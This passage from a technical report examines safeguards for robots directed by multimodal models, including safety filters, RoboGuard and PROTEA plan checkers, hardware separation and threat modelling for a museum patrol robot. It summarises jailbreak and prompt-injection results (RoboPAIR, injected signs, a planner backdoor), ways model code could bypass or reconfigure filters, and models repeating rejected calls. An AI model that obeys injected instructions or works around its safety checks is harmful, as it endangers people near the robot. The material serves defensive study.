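In simulations with a single obstacle, Bao and colleagues found an attack that worked against each of the seven filters. They then reproduced one randomly chosen failure per filter on a real G1. These hardware tests used only the robot's upper body and a fixed obstacle, and one case per filter is too few to give a success rate. In simulation, the original tasks, which counted as safe, brought the robot to within 0.2 to 2.7 millimetres of the obstacle, according to the paper's figures. The results show that all seven filters can fail this way, but they are weaker evidence of danger to a robot with plenty of room.

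In a larger simulation, the team compared its program for finding attacks with choosing the extra task at random. The paper's abstract says the program found three times as many attacks, but the evaluation reports 3,277 for the program and 1,760 for random choice, or 1.86 times as many. The text describes 35 scenarios, but the results table lists 40, and its percentages fit 40 scenarios with 125 trials each.

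The 35.2% failure rate for trials with a randomly chosen extra task matters more for everyday safety, because a user could cause such a failure by accident. But failures could include unfinished tasks as well as collisions. All the scenarios were also already known to be vulnerable, and Bao and colleagues say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are. A deliberate attacker would also need to know the filter's settings, the position of the obstacles and the robot's next task.

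The simplest remedy they suggest is to forbid new tasks during scheduled ones. An integrator can enforce this in ordinary code outside the multimodal model, but the robot will then respond to people more slowly. A predictive layer like the one on the Go2 might also help, but nobody seems to have tested one against this attack. Humanoids' default software does not yet include the seven filters, so for now the weakness mainly affects integrators who add a filter themselves.

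### SafeMind and the moment of foot contact

A walking robot's physics changes every time a foot lands, lifts or slips. Zhang, Shu and Mo (2026), in *SafeMind*, built a filter for this problem and tested it on two robot dogs, the Unitree A1 and ANYmal C. It runs 200 times a second and widens the safety margin when the robot's sensors or its predictions are uncertain. With *h* as the negative of the safety index, its condition is

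$$\mathbb{E}[\dot h] + \alpha h - \kappa\,\sigma_h \ge 0$$

The first term is the expected rate of change of *h*, and *α* plays the same role as the gain *λ*. The last term subtracts the uncertainty *σ*<sub>h</sub> multiplied by a caution factor *κ*. In the earlier example, an uncertainty of 0.1 metres per second and a caution factor of 3 would lower the speed limit from 0.7 to 0.4 metres per second. SafeMind adjusts *α* and *κ* during operation, so the robot moves more cautiously on ice or rubble and speeds up again on firm ground.

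In 2,400 simulated runs on 12 kinds of terrain, the robot broke a safety limit in 0.58% of time steps. The best of the five other controllers, BarrierNet, did so in 1.96%, and an ordinary controller without explicit safety limits did so in 7.84%. The limits included body tilt and foot clearance, so breaking one does not necessarily mean a fall. In a separate comparison, setting the caution factor to zero raised the rate to 5.92%, so much of the benefit seems to come from allowing for uncertainty.

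The hardware tests consisted of 20 trials in each setting. On a slippery indoor floor, SafeMind broke a limit 0.88% of the time, against 3.0% for the best alternative. In another test, the robot had to stay at least 1.5 metres from a moving person. It never came closer with SafeMind, but did so 6 times with BarrierNet and 17 times with the ordinary controller.

The mathematical guarantee covers only the periods between changes in foot contact. When a foot lands or lifts, SafeMind relies on extra margins, fast recalculation and the robot's lower-level stabilising software. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and offer no proof for a whole walk. Their simulations suggest that the practical safeguards work fairly well. In the half-second after a sudden change of terrain, the violation rate rose by 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 to 4.6 for two other controllers. A sudden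 loss of grip was the hardest of the stress tests, with violations in 2.38% of time steps, though none of the 200 runs ended in outright failure.

The filter also needs to run fast. At 50 calculations a second instead of 200, violations rose to 3.02%. SafeMind adjusts commands to the joints, so adding it to a commercial robot dog would probably require the low-level access that bypasses the maker's own balance control. A filter on walking speeds is easier to add, but it relies on the maker's control system for balance.

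### Harm that breaks no limit

A map of occupied ground does not show what occupies it. A filter that uses such a map requires the same clearance from a cardboard box as from a person, and it has no data on whether that person should be left alone. If the required clearance is 0.5 metres, a robot dog can follow someone around a building for hours at a distance of 0.6 metres without triggering the filter.

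Motion limits and safety filters would miss several of the seven harmful tasks in the RoboPAIR tests. A good filter might have stopped the robot from colliding with someone or knocking shelves onto them, and a permitted area could have kept it out of the forbidden zone. But searching for weapons, filming people covertly and carrying a bomb to a suitable spot involve only normal walking, which these safeguards would allow. They would also allow the robot to park in front of an emergency exit, unless the exit is marked on the map.

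To press a lift button or hand someone a cup, a robot needs an exception to its required clearance, and the model often determines which object the robot may touch. If the model mistakes a hand for a cup, the exception lets the robot touch the hand.

Some filters take account of meaning. SafeMind can turn an instruction to keep 1.5 metres from a person into a limit that it updates ten times a second. It lets physical limits override those based on meaning, so the robot may come closer than 1.5 metres if it would otherwise fall. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work that puts filters beneath VLA models for robot arms, including one with limits based on what objects are. Such limits depend on correct labels, so an altered image or a false sign could remove them. A cautious integrator would give unidentified objects the larger clearance.

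Speed is another reason why filters do so little to judge the purpose of a request. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) contrasts fast geometric filters, which avoid interpreting language at every control step, with slower checks that do interpret it. The slower checks should judge the request's purpose before the robot moves.

### Hardware that the model cannot alter

Like a command filter, a safety filter must be protected from any code the model writes. Its program, settings and map of permitted areas all need to be on a computer where that code has no permission to change them. Changing a setting can be as harmful as switching the filter off, and harder to notice. If the required clearance is set to zero, the filter still runs and its log looks normal, but the robot may walk right up to people.

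*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. The capable but unverified model proposes a movement, and a separate monitor decides whether to allow it. If the monitor rejects the movement, a simpler, verified controller takes over. Engineers call this arrangement Simplex. The backup controller doesn't have to do the task, so for a robot dog it might only need to slow down, stand and sit.

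Nesti and colleagues built a version on a single chip. A hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into isolated parts, kept the neural networks and their Linux system in one part. The other part had the sensors, the motors, the monitor and the backup controller. If the networks produced a dangerous output or responded too late, the monitor disconnected them. One chip uses less space and power than two computers, but a flaw in the hypervisor could expose both parts.

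The team tested the design on a pendulum and a wheeled rover. On a legged robot, the monitor would have to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover the robot's balance. Rapid switching back and forth can also make a machine unstable.

On a G1, an integrator can put the model on one added computer and the filter on another, and allow only the filter's computer to send commands to the robot. If the model's computer can reach the robot's network directly, the model's code can bypass the filter. Even when wired correctly, this arrangement restrains only the model. To also stop an intruder on the Locomotion PC, the maker would have to put a filter between that computer and the motors.

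The filter also needs sensor data that the model can't change. If the filter gets its lidar readings from the model's computer, false readings can make an occupied corridor appear empty, and it will approve every step. A separate lidar connected directly to the filter's computer avoids this but adds cost and weight.

The Siemens work cell separates the hardware most thoroughly. A light curtain, a row of beams across the open side of the cell, detects anyone who enters, and a safety-rated controller outside the robot sends the order to stop. A standard formula gives the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard:

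$$S = K\,T + C$$

*K* is a person's assumed approach speed (1.6 metres per second for walking), *T* is the total time to stop, and *C* is an allowance for how far a person can reach in before the beams detect them. Ding and colleagues put *T* at about 1.1 seconds in the worst case, including up to 1 second for the G1 to stop. *KT* is therefore 1.76 metres, which exceeds the cell's 1.5-metre width even before *C* is added. The robot may also be walking towards the curtain.

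The stop command still has to pass through the G1's own computer and balancing software, neither of which is safety-rated. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, two switches cut the power at this stage, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. Cutting the G1's power would make it fall, and nobody has established a failure rate for the software that keeps it standing.

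## Checking requests and plans before the robot moves

A safety filter will let a robot dog sit in front of an emergency exit, because the movement is slow and clear of obstacles. To prevent this, a program needs the information that the door is an exit and a rule against blocking exits. A command filter can apply such rules by accepting, changing or rejecting a request, plan or skill call before it reaches the motion software.

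Suppose a visitor in an office lobby tells a robot dog to wait by the side door, which happens to be the emergency exit. An integrator can make that request pass through five stages before the robot takes a step:

1. A program outside the model identifies the speaker, for example by a badge or an app login, and looks up what that person may ask for.
2. The software establishes whether the words came from that person or from a sign, a loudspeaker or a bystander.
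3. The model turns the request into a plan, written as a list of skill calls. Here the list would be to go to the side door and sit.
4. A checker compares the plan with the rules that apply in this building at this moment.
5. Ordinary code compares each skill call with a list of permitted skills and values.

If visitors may only ask for directions, the first stage rejects the request. The restriction makes the robot less useful to visitors, and it doesn't help when an employee makes the same request without thinking about the door.

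The plan has to be a list because a model's explanation can differ from the commands it sends to the robot. In the BadRobot tests, a planner output an apology along with the harmful command. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about the obstacles around it and then produced plans that ignored them. A checker that reads only the explanation would have approved the plan in both cases.

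### Separating orders from observations

The second stage is hard to carry out inside a multimodal model, which processes orders and observations together. A developer can label one passage as the operator's order and another as something the microphone picked up, but the model can ignore the labels. Newer models still have this problem. *When the World Is the Test Suite* cites tests of GPT-6-series models working through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which 82% to 91% of injection attacks succeeded and the models refused none.

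Separation outside the model is more reliable. An integrator can have a separate program read door signs and pass on only the room number. This keeps a poster that orders the robot to run at someone from reaching the model, provided the camera image is filtered in the same way. The filter also removes "wet floor" warnings unless the integrator adds a category for them, and a swapped number plate can still send the robot to the wrong room.

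A program can verify the speaker's voice before it passes on the transcript, as Steinberg and Gal recommend. This delays every request and will sometimes reject an owner who has a cold. It also discards useful warnings from strangers, so a shouted "stop" needs its own detector.

An integrator who wants the model to read all the text in the scene can check its plan against the operator's request. The checking program receives the request and the plan, but no text from the scene. If the request was to fetch a parcel from room 12 and the plan ends in room 30, the program holds the plan and asks the operator. It also holds the plan if a sign on room 12 correctly says that parcels have moved to room 30.

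### Permitted skills and fixed rules

Comparing each skill call with a list of permitted skills takes less computation than any other check, because ordinary code can do it in far less than a millisecond. With Gemini Robotics ER 2, developers declare the functions that the model may call. Agentpedia's *gemini robotics er 2 developer guide* recommends narrow functions, such as going to a named waypoint, detecting an object, picking something up if the way is clear, and stopping. Each function should also enforce its own range of values, time limit and permitted area, so that it rejects a bad value even if the model gives a plausible reason for it.

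If a skill is removed, the model can't use it, however a request is worded. Integrators should leave out functions that raise speed limits, run programs or restart the robot after an emergency stop. They should also leave out the switch for obstacle avoidance, which the Go2's voice assistant included. Technicians who need these functions can use a separate login that doesn't involve the model.

Restricting a robot to a list of approved actions limits what it can do. A robot that can only visit named waypoints can't follow the instruction "a bit further to the left", and somebody has to add a waypoint for every new place. A list also checks each call separately, so it can miss harm that comes from a combination of calls. Walking to a spot and sitting down are both harmless skills, but together they were enough to deliver the imaginary bomb in the RoboPAIR tests. Even 20 waypoints allow 8,000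 routes with three stops, too many for an integrator to approve one by one.

Some rules about the surroundings are also simple enough for ordinary code. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark of language models that direct a humanoid, uses five conditions with fixed thresholds. One cuts the top speed to 30% when a person is less than a metre away. The others stop the robot if a person comes too close or the camera disconnects, shut it down when the battery is low, and keep it inside its workspace. A separate monitor receives the same distance measurements as the language model. A distance threshold defines "near" exactly, but it can't identify the side door as an emergency exit.

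### RoboGuard: general rules for a particular place

RoboGuard uses a language model to interpret general rules for the robot's current surroundings, and a formal method to enforce the interpreted rules. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, some of whom had already built RoboPAIR, developed it at the University of Pennsylvania and Carnegie Mellon and described it in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025).

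The integrator first writes the general rules in plain English and describes the robot's functions. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software keeps a list of the regions it can enter, the paths between them, and the objects in each region.

A language model then receives the rules, the functions and the map, but never the user's request. It reasons through the rules one at a time and writes down what each forbids or requires here, in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In the office example, a rule against harming people could become

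$$\mathbf{G}\,\lnot\,\text{goto(side door)}$$

where **G** means "always" and ¬ means "not", so that the robot must never go to the side door. RoboGuard joins the formulas for all *n* rules with "and":

$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}$$

An ordinary program does the rest, without a language model. It turns the combined formula into a small state machine and feeds it the plan one action at a time. If the machine ends in an accepting state, the plan satisfies the rules and passes unchanged. Otherwise, the program returns the safety specification in place of the plan. Ravichandran and colleagues describe this as following the user's wishes as far as safety allows. But the published algorithm has only these two outcomes, so one forbidden step can make the program discard an otherwise useful plan.

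The team proves that this second stage never passes a plan that breaks the formula. The proof doesn't cover whether the formula is correct. If the language model leaves out the rule about the side door, the program will approve a plan to block the door, because that plan doesn't break the formula.

For the simulated tests, the researchers wrote ten versions of each of the seven harmful tasks from the RoboPAIR study and tried each one in three kinds of environment, for 210 trials per attack. GPT-4o was both the planner and the rule writer.

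| Attack on the planner | Unsafe plans carried out without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Fixed jailbreak wording | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared on the unguarded planner | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, run against the guarded robot | – | 2.5% |
| The same, with the map visible to the attacker | – | 2.9% |
| The same, with RoboGuard's formulas visible | – | 3.8% |
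| The same, with both visible | – | 5.2% |

Even an attacker who knew exactly how the guard worked rarely succeeded. The remaining failures came from the rule-writing stage, where in some trials the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

The researchers also tested RoboGuard on a real Jackal, the wheeled robot from the earlier study. All 35 RoboPAIR attacks succeeded without the guard, and none succeeded with it. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better result to the easier scenes in the physical test. It may also be partly due to chance, because a guard that lets through 2.3% of attacks would stop 35 in a row about 44% of the time.

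In one physical trial, the planner was instructed to find a person and run into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard allowed the robot to explore. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard wrote a rule that kept the robot from driving to that person's location. Checking only the original plan would have missed the danger.

Each check takes one model query and about 4,330 tokens (short pieces of text), while the attacker needed 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. Skipping the written reasoning wouldn't save an integrator much time, and it raised the attack success rate in the office environments from 4.3% to 12.8%. The rate rose to 25.7% when the experimenters also made the model's answers more random.

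RoboGuard blocked none of the ten safe tasks, either in simulation or on the Jackal. All ten involved finding objects or inspecting harmless areas. A guard that wrongly rejects 10% of safe tasks would still make no errors in a single run of ten about a third of the time, so the result doesn't show how often RoboGuard would block safe tasks during a month of normal work.

None of the tests used a legged robot, but a robot dog whose planner calls a "go to" function could use the same method, since the guard checks destinations rather than footsteps. Ravichandran and colleagues warn that temporal logic may not suit cases in which the robot's dynamics matter for safety. A formula can forbid a robot dog from using a staircase, but it doesn't determine how fast the robot can safely turn at the top.

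### PROTEA: judging each step in the light of earlier ones

A plan can be harmful even if each step is ordinary. For example, a robot might put someone's medicine in a cardboard box and, a few steps later, throw the box away. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, IROS 2026) presents a checker for such plans. Several of the same researchers also worked on MuTRAP, the backdoor that made a planner attack a toy hand.

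PROTEA first removes objects irrelevant to the plan from the description of the surroundings. A language model then judges the first action, using the current state of the remaining objects and a record of the actions so far. If it judges the action safe, a second model call works out how the action changes the surroundings, for example that the medicine is now in the box. The judge then assesses the next action using the updated state. If the judge finds something malicious, the robot stops and the planner must make a new plan with added restrictions.

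To measure this, the team took 750 harmless plans from VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores, and inserted harmful actions into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The researchers report each judge's precision, the share of its alarms that were justified, and its recall, the share of malicious plans it caught.

| Judge | Whole plan in one look: precision | Recall | PROTEA: precision | Recall |
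|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% | 80.7% | 92.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% | 75.4% | 85.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% | 68.9% | 94.6% |

For these three models, PROTEA caught about as many malicious plans as a single check of the whole plan, but raised many more false alarms. The models flagged steps that looked suspicious in isolation, such as walking towards a bin, and classified wasteful actions, such as throwing away clean towels, as malicious. On a real robot, where almost every plan is harmless, a much larger share of the alarms would be false than in these tests.

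PROTEA did help three weaker judges, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Phi-4, which caught only 78.7%, 53.2% and 50.7% of malicious plans when they looked at whole plans. The step-by-step method improved their recall substantially, even on the hardest plans. Removing irrelevant objects alone raised recall by up to about 30% on medium and hard plans. Altaweel and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the method to suit the judge. In Popular Science, co-author Shiqi Zhang calls PROTEA "reasonably accurate", which fits the recall figures better than the precision figures.

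The method is also slow. A plan with 20 safe steps needs about 40 model calls, or 80 seconds if each takes two seconds. The robot could carry out one step while the judge checks the next, but it would then have done part of a harmful plan before the judge flagged it. This is acceptable if the completed steps are harmless, such as when the medicine is still in the box, but less so if the robot has already poured bleach into a cup.

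The physical demonstration used a robot arm on a wheeled base. The robot carried out a harmful plan and dropped the medicine into the bin, so the demonstration is evidence of the danger but not of how well PROTEA prevents it. For a robot dog without an arm, the same kind of check would matter mainly for the sequence of places the robot visits and pictures it takes. For example, it might photograph a door lock and then a staff timetable.

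### What Google builds into its models

Google also tries to make the planning model itself refuse dangerous actions. Google DeepMind uses layers of semantic, physical and operational protection, each meant to cover gaps in the others, and compares this approach to slices of Swiss cheese. Semantic protection concerns the meaning of an action, such as whether an object is dangerous to hand to someone.

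The company measures this with a set of tests called ASIMOV and has also trained its models on ASIMOV data. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) reports that after such training, the first Gemini Robotics-ER models scored about the same as the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Written rules can help, but their wording matters. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared several "constitutions", or sets of principles for the model to consult. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements 89.7% of the time without a constitution, 94.7% with one of the robot constitutions, and 87.6% with Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. GPT-4 Turbo reached 92.0% with the Three Laws. An integrator can't assume that a set of rules will work equally well after a change of model.

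*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, which added videos and reasoning tasks that involve physical constraints. According to *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the benchmark uses accounts of injuries and robots' physical limits to create realistic scenes that change from safe to unsafe. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) found that models performed differently on text than on images or video and had trouble respecting the limits of a particular robot body. Small models and models with less computing time usually did worse. A robot maker who picks a faster model to shorten pauses may therefore get a less safe one.

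Google's models have improved since then. Graesser and Xu (2026) report in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the April model, ER 1.6, improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% on written injury scenarios and 10% on videos. It also follows limits such as "don't handle liquids" better than Flash when pointing to objects the robot may pick up, though Flash was better at drawing boxes around them. In July, Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 had outperformed ER 1.6 and other frontier models on two safety tests.

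A further benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, came with ER 2 and tests the model as a supervisor of other software. Parada says it measures whether the model refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible and asks for human help when it is uncertain. These are the right abilities to test for a command filter. However, the terms in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) prohibit using the company's robotics models in healthcare, transport and other settings where a malfunction could foreseeably cause injury, so the company doesn't offer the model's judgement as sufficient protection there.

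These safeguards are attractive because they need no separate program and add little delay. But they run inside the model that an attacker is trying to influence. In tests by Lin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, adding everyday objects to the picture reversed many of ER 2's refusals. A checker that never saw those pictures would not have had that weakness.

Making a model more cautious can also make it less useful. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, a test with 161 household scenarios, in which agents prompted to reason about safety were safer but finished fewer tasks. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) similarly criticizes guards that only block, because they abandon the task when it might be better, for example, to turn off the stove and carry on.

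### Asking a person

A person can decide cases that the rules don't settle. If the robot asks the receptionist whether it may wait at the side door, the receptionist will probably know about the exit. But the robot has to wait for an answer, and it can't do the task if nobody is available. If it asks often, people may also start to approve its requests without reading them.

The integrator should specify in ordinary code which actions need approval, such as entering a private office or using an arm near a person. ASIMOV-Agentic tests whether a model asks when it is uncertain, but a deceived model may be certain. In the RoboSpoof experiment, the models had a clear picture of an apple, so nothing prompted them to ask. The approval screen should show the skill calls and a live picture from a source outside the model, because the model's summary could repeat its mistake.

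After a refusal, the robot must also get new approval before it tries again. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a humanoid that a person steers through virtual reality to operate one of several neighbouring switches. A filter limits where the arm can move, depending on the chosen switch. If the arm reaches the boundary, it returns to its starting pose and waits for new authorisation, and the operator can't restart it by holding the same command. The same rule would suit a model-controlled robot, because a model may repeat a rejected call until one gets through.

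After stopping for a person, ER 2 resumes work by itself, whereas the Siemens work cell described by Ding and colleagues requires someone to clear the cell and acknowledge the stop at a control panel before the G1 may move again. ER 2's method avoids the walk to the panel, but the robot could restart while someone crouching behind a table is out of the camera's view.

### When the checker makes the planner's mistake

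A checker adds little protection if it fails in the same cases as the planner. Suppose a planner produces a dangerous plan in 10% of difficult situations and a checker misses 10% of dangerous plans. If the two fail independently, the robot carries out a dangerous plan in 1% of those situations, but if they always fail together, it does so in 10%, the same as with no checker. Two models trained on similar text and images may well share many failures, and RoboGuard used GPT-4o in both roles.

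For jailbreaks, however, the RoboGuard results are a good answer to this objection. Giving the planner and the rule writer separate inputs mattered more than using different models would have. The same model that made unsafe plans in 92.3% of trials could write rules that stopped nearly all of them, because the attacker's wording never reached the copy that wrote the rules and that copy had a different task. Once it had written a correct formula, no argument could change the outcome of the formal check.

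RoboGuard protects less well against mistakes about the scene, because its planner and rule writer use the same map. If the mapping software labels a person as a coat stand, both models will treat the person as one, and the formal check will pass a plan to walk into them. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that a badly compromised map would cause failures. The strongest attackers in their tests could read the map but didn't alter it.

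Text on a hostile sign could also reach the rule writer through the map. If the software stores the words on a label as an object's name, they enter the rule writer's prompt, which was supposed to be shielded from them. An integrator can limit object names to a fixed vocabulary, but then the map can't describe anything unusual. A second camera or a lidar with its own recognition software would address false images better than a second language model looking at the same picture.

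Judging plans with a different model from the planner helps against a backdoor. PROTEA assumes a trusted judge, and a trigger planted in the planner's adaptation would not affect a judge from another supplier. The judge still needs an accurate description of the room and the relevant knowledge. An independent judge can perform poorly, as PROTEA's weaker judges did on recall.

### What each kind of filter misses

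In the side-door case, a command filter with a labelled map can reject the plan to block the exit before the robot moves, while a safety filter that checks speeds and distances would allow it. Marking the exit as a forbidden area in the motion software would also stop the robot from blocking it, but only if someone anticipated the problem. The RoboGuard tests included a task to block an exit, and the language model derived the restriction from the rule against harm and the map.

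Suppose an employee sends the robot down a corridor to fetch a parcel. The command filter approves the request because the employee has permission, the plan breaks no rule and every skill is on the list. Ten seconds later, someone steps out of a doorway just ahead. RoboGuard could add the person to its map and write a new rule, but even a fast model query takes 2.5 seconds, during which a robot moving at one metre per second walks 2.5 metres. When ER 2 had to locate events in a video, its timing was off by 0.96 seconds on average, or about a metre of walking. A safety filter that runs 200 times a second can start braking at once.

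A robot can also carry out a good plan unsafely when nobody steps in its way. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports on SafeVLA-Bench, which checks the movements of simulated robots that handle objects. Tabletop policies that completed more than 90% of their tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes. In a simulated kitchen, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one safety condition. Checking only the plans would not have revealed this unsafe behavior.

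The two filters can also interfere with each other. If the robot is at the emergency exit when the fire alarm goes off, people will crowd around it, and the safety filter will hold it still to avoid hitting them. The robot then blocks the door for as long as they are there. The command filter has to keep the robot away from the exit beforehand, because once people surround it, neither filter can find a safe movement.

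## How the risks are measured and judged

A robot dog with working filters, speed limits and a wired stop can still hurt someone or spy on them, so whoever deploys it has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable in a particular place. An assessor starts with threat modelling, which means listing the likely attackers and the access each one has, and tracing how each could reach the motors. The assessor then estimates how often an attack would succeed and how much harm it would do, tests those estimates, and decides what risk to accept.

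### A patrol robot in a museum

Suppose a 30-kilogram robot dog patrols the ground floor of a museum during opening hours. A multimodal model on a cloud server receives the robot's camera images and what visitors say to it. The model can call four skills: walk to one of twelve waypoints, take a picture, speak, and sit. The robot walks at up to 1 metre per second with obstacle avoidance on.

The museum is invented, but companies are preparing robots for such work. AMC Robotics has started producing Kyro, a patrol robot with legs and wheels, for warehouses, data centres and commercial properties. It expects to begin US sales in early 2027, subject to regulatory approval. Kyro patrols on a schedule, and an operator can take over remotely. The company does not say that a multimodal model directs the robot.

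Sabouri's February 2026 survey of remotely operated robot dogs describes an attacker by four properties:

$$\mathcal{A} = \langle C, K, O, R \rangle$$

*C* is the attacker's capability, which has three levels: an opportunist who uses published exploits from a distance, a nearby attacker who knows the robot's wireless protocols, and a state-backed group with access to the supply chain or firmware. *K* is what the attacker knows, such as the robot's gait or its encryption keys. *O* is the attacker's aim, such as disrupting the robot or stealing data. *R* is the attacker's resources, such as a network connection, radio equipment or physical proximity.

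A museum visitor who talks to the robot fits none of the survey's three capability levels, because its unskilled attackers work remotely and its nearby attackers are experts. Connecting a multimodal model to the robot lets a nearby person with no technical skill attack it. The survey also assumes that nobody has physical access to the robot while it is operating, which is unrealistic in a museum.

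An attacker's knowledge of the model also matters. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything including the model's weights, from gray-box attackers, who may know which model the robot uses and which functions it can call but can't access the motor controllers or hardware safety filters. Black-box attackers can only talk to the robot. A visitor would usually be a black-box attacker, while a former employee of the integrator could be a gray-box one.

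| Attacker in the museum | Access | Path to the motors | Protections on that path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor who talks to the robot | Microphone | Transcript, model, skill call, walking software | Speaker check, refusal, plan check, skill list, obstacle avoidance |
| Someone who leaves a sign | Camera | Image, model, skill call, walking software | Plan check, skill list, obstacle avoidance |
| Intruder in radio range or on the Wi-Fi | Network or Bluetooth | Main computer, motors | Updates, separate network, wired stop |
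| Contractor after closing time | Ports on the robot | Firmware, motors | Locked storage, signed firmware, wired stop |
| Supplier of the model or its adaptation | Training or updates | Model, skill call, walking software | Independent plan check, skill list, obstacle avoidance |

The table shows that spending on a better-trained model helps against the visitor and the sign but is wasted against the intruder and the contractor, whose attack paths don't include the model.

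To estimate likelihood, the assessor follows one path from attempt to harm and multiplies the number of attempts by the probability of each later step. Suppose the museum has 500 visitors a day and one in 1,000 tries to make the robot misbehave, or about 180 attempts a year. If 5% of them succeed, the robot makes nine unwanted skill calls a year. If someone is in the robot's way in one of ten such cases, and obstacle avoidance misses them one time in twenty, the robot walks into a person about once in 22 years.

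All these figures are guesses, and the assessor should replace them with measurements where possible. The calculation still shows which protections matter for which harm. If the nine unwanted calls are requests to photograph somebody, for example, obstacle avoidance prevents none of them. Multiplying is wrong for an intruder with root access, because protections that fail separately in the visitor's case fail together when the intruder can switch off obstacle avoidance, raise the speed and steer towards people.

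The severity of a collision depends partly on energy. The robot has 15 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and 135 joules at 3 metres per second, a speed that an intruder might unlock. For comparison, Sabouri equates 225 joules with dropping a 15-kilogram weight from 1.5 metres. If the robot fell down a staircase three metres high, it would lose about 880 joules, though over several impacts. Keeping the patrol away from the top of the stairs may protect visitors more than halving the robot's speed would.

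Testing can start in simulation. In August, VicOne (2026), a company that sells security for robots, released a free add-on for Nvidia's Isaac Sim. It introduces selected attacks into a developer's robot model and shows whether the robot strays from its task or exceeds its operating limits. A simulation won't show whether the microphone picks up a shout in an echoing hall, so the assessor also has to test the real robot in the museum, with dummies in place of visitors. For attacks on the command link, Sabouri proposes measuring how many unauthorised commands the system detects and how quickly it responds, and for jamming, also counting falls. Sabouri also proposes repeating the trials on different terrain and reporting margins of error.

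### The February survey's scores for robot dogs

Sabouri also scored commercial robots from 0 to 10 on five aspects of security, using makers' documents, published flaws and earlier research. A critical published flaw lowers the score by three points, a high-severity flaw by two and a medium-severity flaw by one. Where sources disagreed, Sabouri used the lower score.

| Aspect | Spot | ANYmal | Xiaomi CyberDog | Unitree Go1, Go2 and G1 | Ghost Robotics Vision 60 |
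|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | 9 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Authentication (login checks) | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Firmware security | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| History of flaws | 9 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 8.8 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Confidence in the score | High | Low | Medium | High | High |

The sixth robot, the X30 from Deep Robotics, got no score because too little information was public.

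ANYmal's score deserves the least trust. The survey calls its security opaque, with no independent audit and no public details of its encryption or login system, yet gives each a 7. Its 8 for history of flaws reflects the lack of published flaws, which, as Sabouri also warns, may only mean that few outsiders have looked.

Unitree and Ghost Robotics both average 2.2, but Ghost scores lower on encryption and authentication, which is a bigger problem in the museum, where strangers can get within radio range. To reflect this, Sabouri recalculated the averages with double weight on authentication and firmware, and reports 2.0 for Unitree and 1.4 for Ghost. But applying that weighting to the scores in the table gives 2.3 for Unitree and 2.0 for Ghost, so the gap is about half as large as the survey reports.

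The literature search ended in December 2025, so the scores don't reflect Unitree's later patches or the flaws that Laflamme published in August 2026. One score for Unitree also covers three robots whose software has changed at different times.

For a robot controlled by a multimodal model, the most important omission is the model itself, which none of the five aspects covers. A museum could buy the robot with the best score, connect it to an easily manipulated model, and still have a robot that follows instructions written on a poster. The survey does discuss the RoboPAIR jailbreaks, and concludes that model refusals must be backed by checks on physical limits and on each action.

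Sabouri acknowledges that there is little direct evidence. Of the survey's roughly 130 sources, only 15 are peer-reviewed studies validated on robot dogs. Another 74 come from neighbouring fields such as cars and drones, and the rest are manufacturers' documents, vulnerability notices and similar material. Many of the attack demonstrations had fewer than 50 trials. Sabouri advises readers to treat high success rates as proof that an attack can work under favourable conditions, not as a forecast of how often it will succeed.

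### What a CVSS score leaves out

Assessors usually rate the severity of a single software flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). They answer eight questions about the flaw. Five concern the attack: how far away the attacker can be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, whether a user has to do something, and whether it can affect parts beyond the flawed component. The other three concern the damage to confidentiality (who can read data), integrity (whether data stay correct) and availability (whether the system keeps working).

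Campazas-Vega, Miguel-Diez and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Issues in Robotic Platforms*, applied version 3 to the Unitree A1, an older robot dog.

| Flaw in the A1 | CVSS score |
|---|---|
| Unlimited guesses at the login password | 9.0 |
| Camera picture that an attacker can replace | 8.0 |
| Physical ports without a login | 7.5 |
| Camera picture that an attacker can cut off | 5.7 |
| Camera picture that anyone on the network can watch | 5.7 |

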